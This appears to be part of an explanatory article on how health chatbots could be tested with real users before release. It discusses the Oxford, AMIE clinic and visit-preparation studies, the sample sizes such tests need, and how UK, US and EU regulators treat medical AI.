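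The comparison with drug trials is weaker in one respect, because a tablet contains the same ingredients years after its trial, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. The MHRA has seen this problem in its AI Airlock, a programme for working out how to regulate medical AI. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* says frequent updates make it hard to keep an accurate picture of a product's safety. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* adds that the behavior of products built on language models can change significantly because of the model alone.

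A drug also has a stated use, while people ask chatbots about anything, and ten scenarios cover very little of that. No one can recall a model like Llama 3, because Meta has published its weights. A testing requirement would therefore have to apply to the products people use, not to the models inside them. That would be sensible anyway, because some of the dangerous faults in the WhatsApp services described earlier were in the software around the model.

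Tests before release would miss rare failures, as drug trials miss rare side effects. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 5,000. A trial with 1,000 users would have an 82% chance of including no such case (0.9998^1,000). According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI reports that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. At that scale, the same failure rate would affect about 46,000 people a week. User tests can show whether people usually make better decisions with a chatbot, but finding rare dangers also requires monitoring after release.

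### What a test would have to specify

Bean and colleagues leave the design of future tests open, and the design would largely determine which products pass.

The comparison group is harder to choose now than it was in 2024. Search engines now put AI summaries above many results, and *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (Digital Health, 2025) reports that 24% of 2,000 UK patients surveyed turned to AI and social media for health guidance. If a new control group used its normal sources, some members would therefore be using chatbots. That comparison is right for testing whether a product improves on what people do today, but it could hide a weakness that all chatbots share, which a second control group without AI would reveal. For an update to an existing product, the most useful comparison is with the version it would replace.

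Tests should measure what the user decides to do, since good advice doesn't help a user who misunderstands it. Choosing the right care matters more than naming the illness, because someone who goes to A&E with a brain hemorrhage will get treatment even if they can't name it. If a test requires users to name conditions, it should require exactly one.

A fixed pass mark would cause trouble. If a chatbot's users had to choose the right care 80% of the time, every group in the Oxford study would fail, including the people without a chatbot. A more reasonable requirement is that users do better than the control group by a margin set in advance. The number of answers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement is

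*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' success rates. For an improvement of ten points over the Oxford control group's 42.3%, this gives about 390 answers per group. A regulator might instead accept a chatbot that is no more than five points worse than people's usual sources. Demonstrating that would take about 1,530 answers per group, assuming the two are in fact equally good.

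Tests need to count missed emergencies separately, because a chatbot could raise average accuracy by reassuring people with colds while sending fewer people with hemorrhages to the hospital. If two scenarios in ten were emergencies, only 78 of 390 answers would be about emergencies, and the margin of error for those would be about 11 percentage points. A safety test would need a much higher share of emergencies than people encounter in ordinary life.

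An average can also hide poor results for some users. SymptomAI, for instance, was more accurate for people with advanced degrees, even when everyone had filled in the same questionnaire. A test would need enough people from each of three groups: older people, people with limited English and people who find health information hard to follow. With 100 people in a group, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the test would reveal only large failures.

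Repeating a full trial after every small change to a chatbot would be unworkable, but small changes can matter. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction, the models stopped giving advice before they had asked questions. One workable rule would be to run automated tests after every change and repeat the user test when the company replaces the underlying model or the automated scores move by more than an agreed amount. The testers would need to keep some scenarios secret, since developers could train their models on published ones.

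### A supervised test in a Boston clinic

The more realistic stages of testing involve people with real medical problems. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients, at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician was meant to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand.

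A physician watched every conversation live on a video call while the patient shared their screen. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the interaction caused serious distress, if the advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data.

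The researchers also chose patients cautiously. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or lacked a laptop or desktop computer.

The physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though with so few, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. They spoke up in three conversations, giving help that users of an unsupervised chatbot would not have had. In one, the physician checked symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the physician corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

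The researchers analyzed 98 patients, after two missed their appointments. Eight weeks later, they checked medical records for the final diagnosis. It was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 88 patients (90%) and was its top suggestion for 55 (56%). Physicians who did not know the source of each list also compared AMIE's diagnoses with the clinicians'. The researchers had cut both lists to the same length, because AMIE's longer lists could have revealed their source. The physicians found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

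The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE improved anyone's care. Every patient already had an appointment, so the study barely tests the decision that most Oxford participants got wrong, which was where to go for help. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's handling of real emergencies has not been studied, and that patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

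Halfway through the study, AMIE became slow, and the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality and analyzed all the patients together. Under a strict rule that each new version must be tested separately, these would be two tests of about 50 patients each. With no stops in 50 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be nearly 6%.

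The study gives a good reason to test with patients and not only with actors. Patients, who unlike actors are sharing their own private medical history, rated their conversations lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. Fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

### A randomized test with people preparing for appointments

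Live supervision by a physician is impractical for thousands of users. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used lighter oversight for a less risky task, offering American users of the Google Health app a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's visit. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 5,960 adults consented, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of three versions in a 1:2:2 ratio.

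All three versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control version had brief instructions to answer health questions and keep a summary for the visit. The other two followed a ten-step plan, one of them with shorter replies. Both asked about the visit, explained what was likely to happen and helped the user decide what to ask. Because these two versions performed similarly, the researchers combined their results.

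| Result | Control chatbot | Structured chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Users who felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Users satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Conversations clinicians rated comprehensive at every step | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Conversations clinicians rated safe at every step | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The users' ratings come from 460 surveys, and the clinicians' ratings come from 272 completed conversations. The difference in safety was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about five points, so the structured chatbots could have been up to eight points worse.

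Nobody watched these conversations as they happened. Users saw a warning that the tool was experimental, that no professional had reviewed its output and that they should call emergency services in an emergency. The study excluded people who were pregnant or had mental health disorders or sexually transmitted infections. Three primary care clinicians read a sample of conversations afterwards. Such a review can reveal dangerous advice, but too late to protect the person who received it. The clinicians read only completed conversations, and 42% of the conversations in the analysis ended early.

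Most of the 5,960 people never used the chatbot, and the final analysis covers 802. The researchers excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health, started from the wrong part of the app or held by ineligible people. These exclusions removed 63% of the control group's conversations and 54% of the rest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This could have biased the results, although it's hard to tell in which direction.

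The study also has little data on what happened at the appointments. Only 59 people reported in a follow-up survey that they had seen a clinician, 13 of them from the control group. About 70% in each group had raised the topics they prepared. Because the control group had a chatbot too, the study shows that better instructions can make a chatbot more helpful, but it does not show that a chatbot is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

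Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' ratings and clinicians' ratings, and concluded that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. They tested only whether the correlation was stronger than 0.30, so they could have missed a weaker one. Their conclusion still fits the Oxford result with GPT-4o, so user ratings alone would be a poor way to decide whether a chatbot is ready for release.

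| | Oxford study | Clinic study | Visit-preparation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 1,298 volunteers with written cases | 98 patients with booked appointments | 802 users of a health app |
| Comparison group | People using their usual sources | No patients without AMIE | People using a chatbot with brief instructions |
| Main outcomes | Conditions named and care chosen | Stopped conversations, quality and experience | Users' sense of being prepared |
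| Protection for participants | The illnesses were invented | A physician watched every conversation | A warning on the screen |

### Mass use, delay and cost

It is too late to test existing health chatbots before release, but companies could test each new model before it replaces the last. Besides ChatGPT's weekly 230 million, Digital Health Insights reports that Microsoft's Copilot products answer 50 million consumer health questions a day, so withdrawing these products until someone has tested them is hardly realistic. Companies could also release each new model to a small, randomly chosen share of users first and compare those users' decisions with everyone else's. Mass use makes this easier because companies already have the participants.

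Flashman (2026), the chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, draws a different conclusion from mass use, arguing in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that the public needs to learn how to use these tools. Flashman accepts that the NHS has no obvious mandate to teach this. Lessons might help, and the Beijing trial described earlier was designed to test whether they do. But they reach only people who take them, and someone with a sudden severe headache is unlikely to take a lesson before asking a chatbot. Lessons would also need testing with users, so they are not really an alternative to the Oxford proposal.

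Speed is a more serious problem. The final Oxford paper appeared almost 16 months after the last participant finished, but most of that time went on analysis, writing and peer review. The participants completed their tasks in less than eight weeks, and Bean and colleagues released a first version of the paper about six months later, in April 2025. A company with its scenarios and scoring ready could have results in weeks and publish them with the model.

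This answer works only for tests with written scenarios. The Boston clinic needed about seven months to complete 100 conversations, even though it had 1,452 urgent care visits in that period. If every new model needed its own clinic study, most would be out of date before the study ended. It would make more sense to reserve clinic studies for new kinds of product, such as one that sends patients home without a doctor's involvement, and to use quick scenario tests for updates. Delay also harms people if the new model is better, because they keep getting worse advice while they wait.

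For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or no care at all, so a chatbot that is worse than a doctor could still help them. This is a good reason not to require chatbots to match doctors. They still need to be tested, because after the Oxford result we can't assume that a chatbot works better than a search engine. A future trial could also include a group that gets no help.

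The last objection to user tests is that simulated patients cost less, but user tests with written cases are also cheap. The 1,298 Oxford participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. At the same rate, a trial with 390 answers in each of two groups would cost less than £1,000 in payments, before platform fees. Paying doctors to write and check the scenarios probably costs far more, but a good simulation needs them too. In the Oxford study, simulated patients did much better than real people, so the saving is small compared with what a developer could miss. Developers can also use both methods, as Google did when it refined AMIE on simulated patients before patients in Boston used it.

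Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, points out in The Star that written cases also do not show how people would talk about their own health. A good result on written cases would therefore not show that a product is safe, but a bad one would still be a warning.

### What regulators require

British rules depend mainly on what a product is for. According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to be a medical device. A model that someone develops, adapts or directs toward medical purposes probably is one. The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that such products must meet the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, device manufacturers have also had to monitor their products after release and report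 and investigate serious problems.

This approach puts the strictest rules on the products that are most open about their medical purpose. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States but held it back from the UK and the EU while it worked through additional compliance measures. Meanwhile, people in Britain could ask ordinary ChatGPT about the same symptoms. The MHRA's own workshop on intended purpose recognized part of the problem, which is that a manufacturer's intentions do not always determine a language model's output.

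In September 2026, a British national commission published its advice on regulating AI in healthcare, as announced in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The health technology site HTN reports that the recommendations include user-centered design and clearer communication about safety concerns. Neither official announcement mentions a duty to test general chatbots with users before release.

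American and EU law also define a medical device largely by its intended purpose. For AI tools in the United States that are not devices, HIT Consultant (2025) describes oversight divided among several agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive marketing, and other offices enforce rules on health records, privacy and discrimination. A company that advertised its chatbot as a reliable doctor could face enforcement, but only after making the claim.

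Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health is in practice an unregulated medical device because people will use it for diagnosis. Martin says the Food and Drug Administration should be required to act. The same reasoning could apply to ordinary chatbots, since millions of people already ask them about symptoms. Regulating by actual use would treat the two kinds of product alike, but it would also make a company responsible for uses it had told people to avoid.

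In the UK, the US and the EU, a company can currently release a general chatbot marketed without medical claims without showing a device regulator any evidence of how its users fare. Chatbots that count as medical devices must meet general safety and performance requirements, but these do not specify a randomized comparison of users' decisions.

### What developers have published

Google has published the most on tests of health chatbots with real people, including the SymptomAI and Wayfinding AI studies and the two described above. In response to the Oxford study, an OpenAI spokesperson cited internal data and told the New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted, that newer models make far fewer errors, including in potentially urgent situations. Those data cover the models' replies but not what users decided after reading them. Meta did not respond to the newspaper.

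The four Google studies recorded the chatbot's diagnoses, experts' opinions of the conversations, or how users felt. None measured whether people chose the right care after talking to the chatbot. Google already randomly assigns thousands of app users to different versions of a chatbot, so it could ask each user at the end where they plan to go for help and have doctors judge a sample of the answers.
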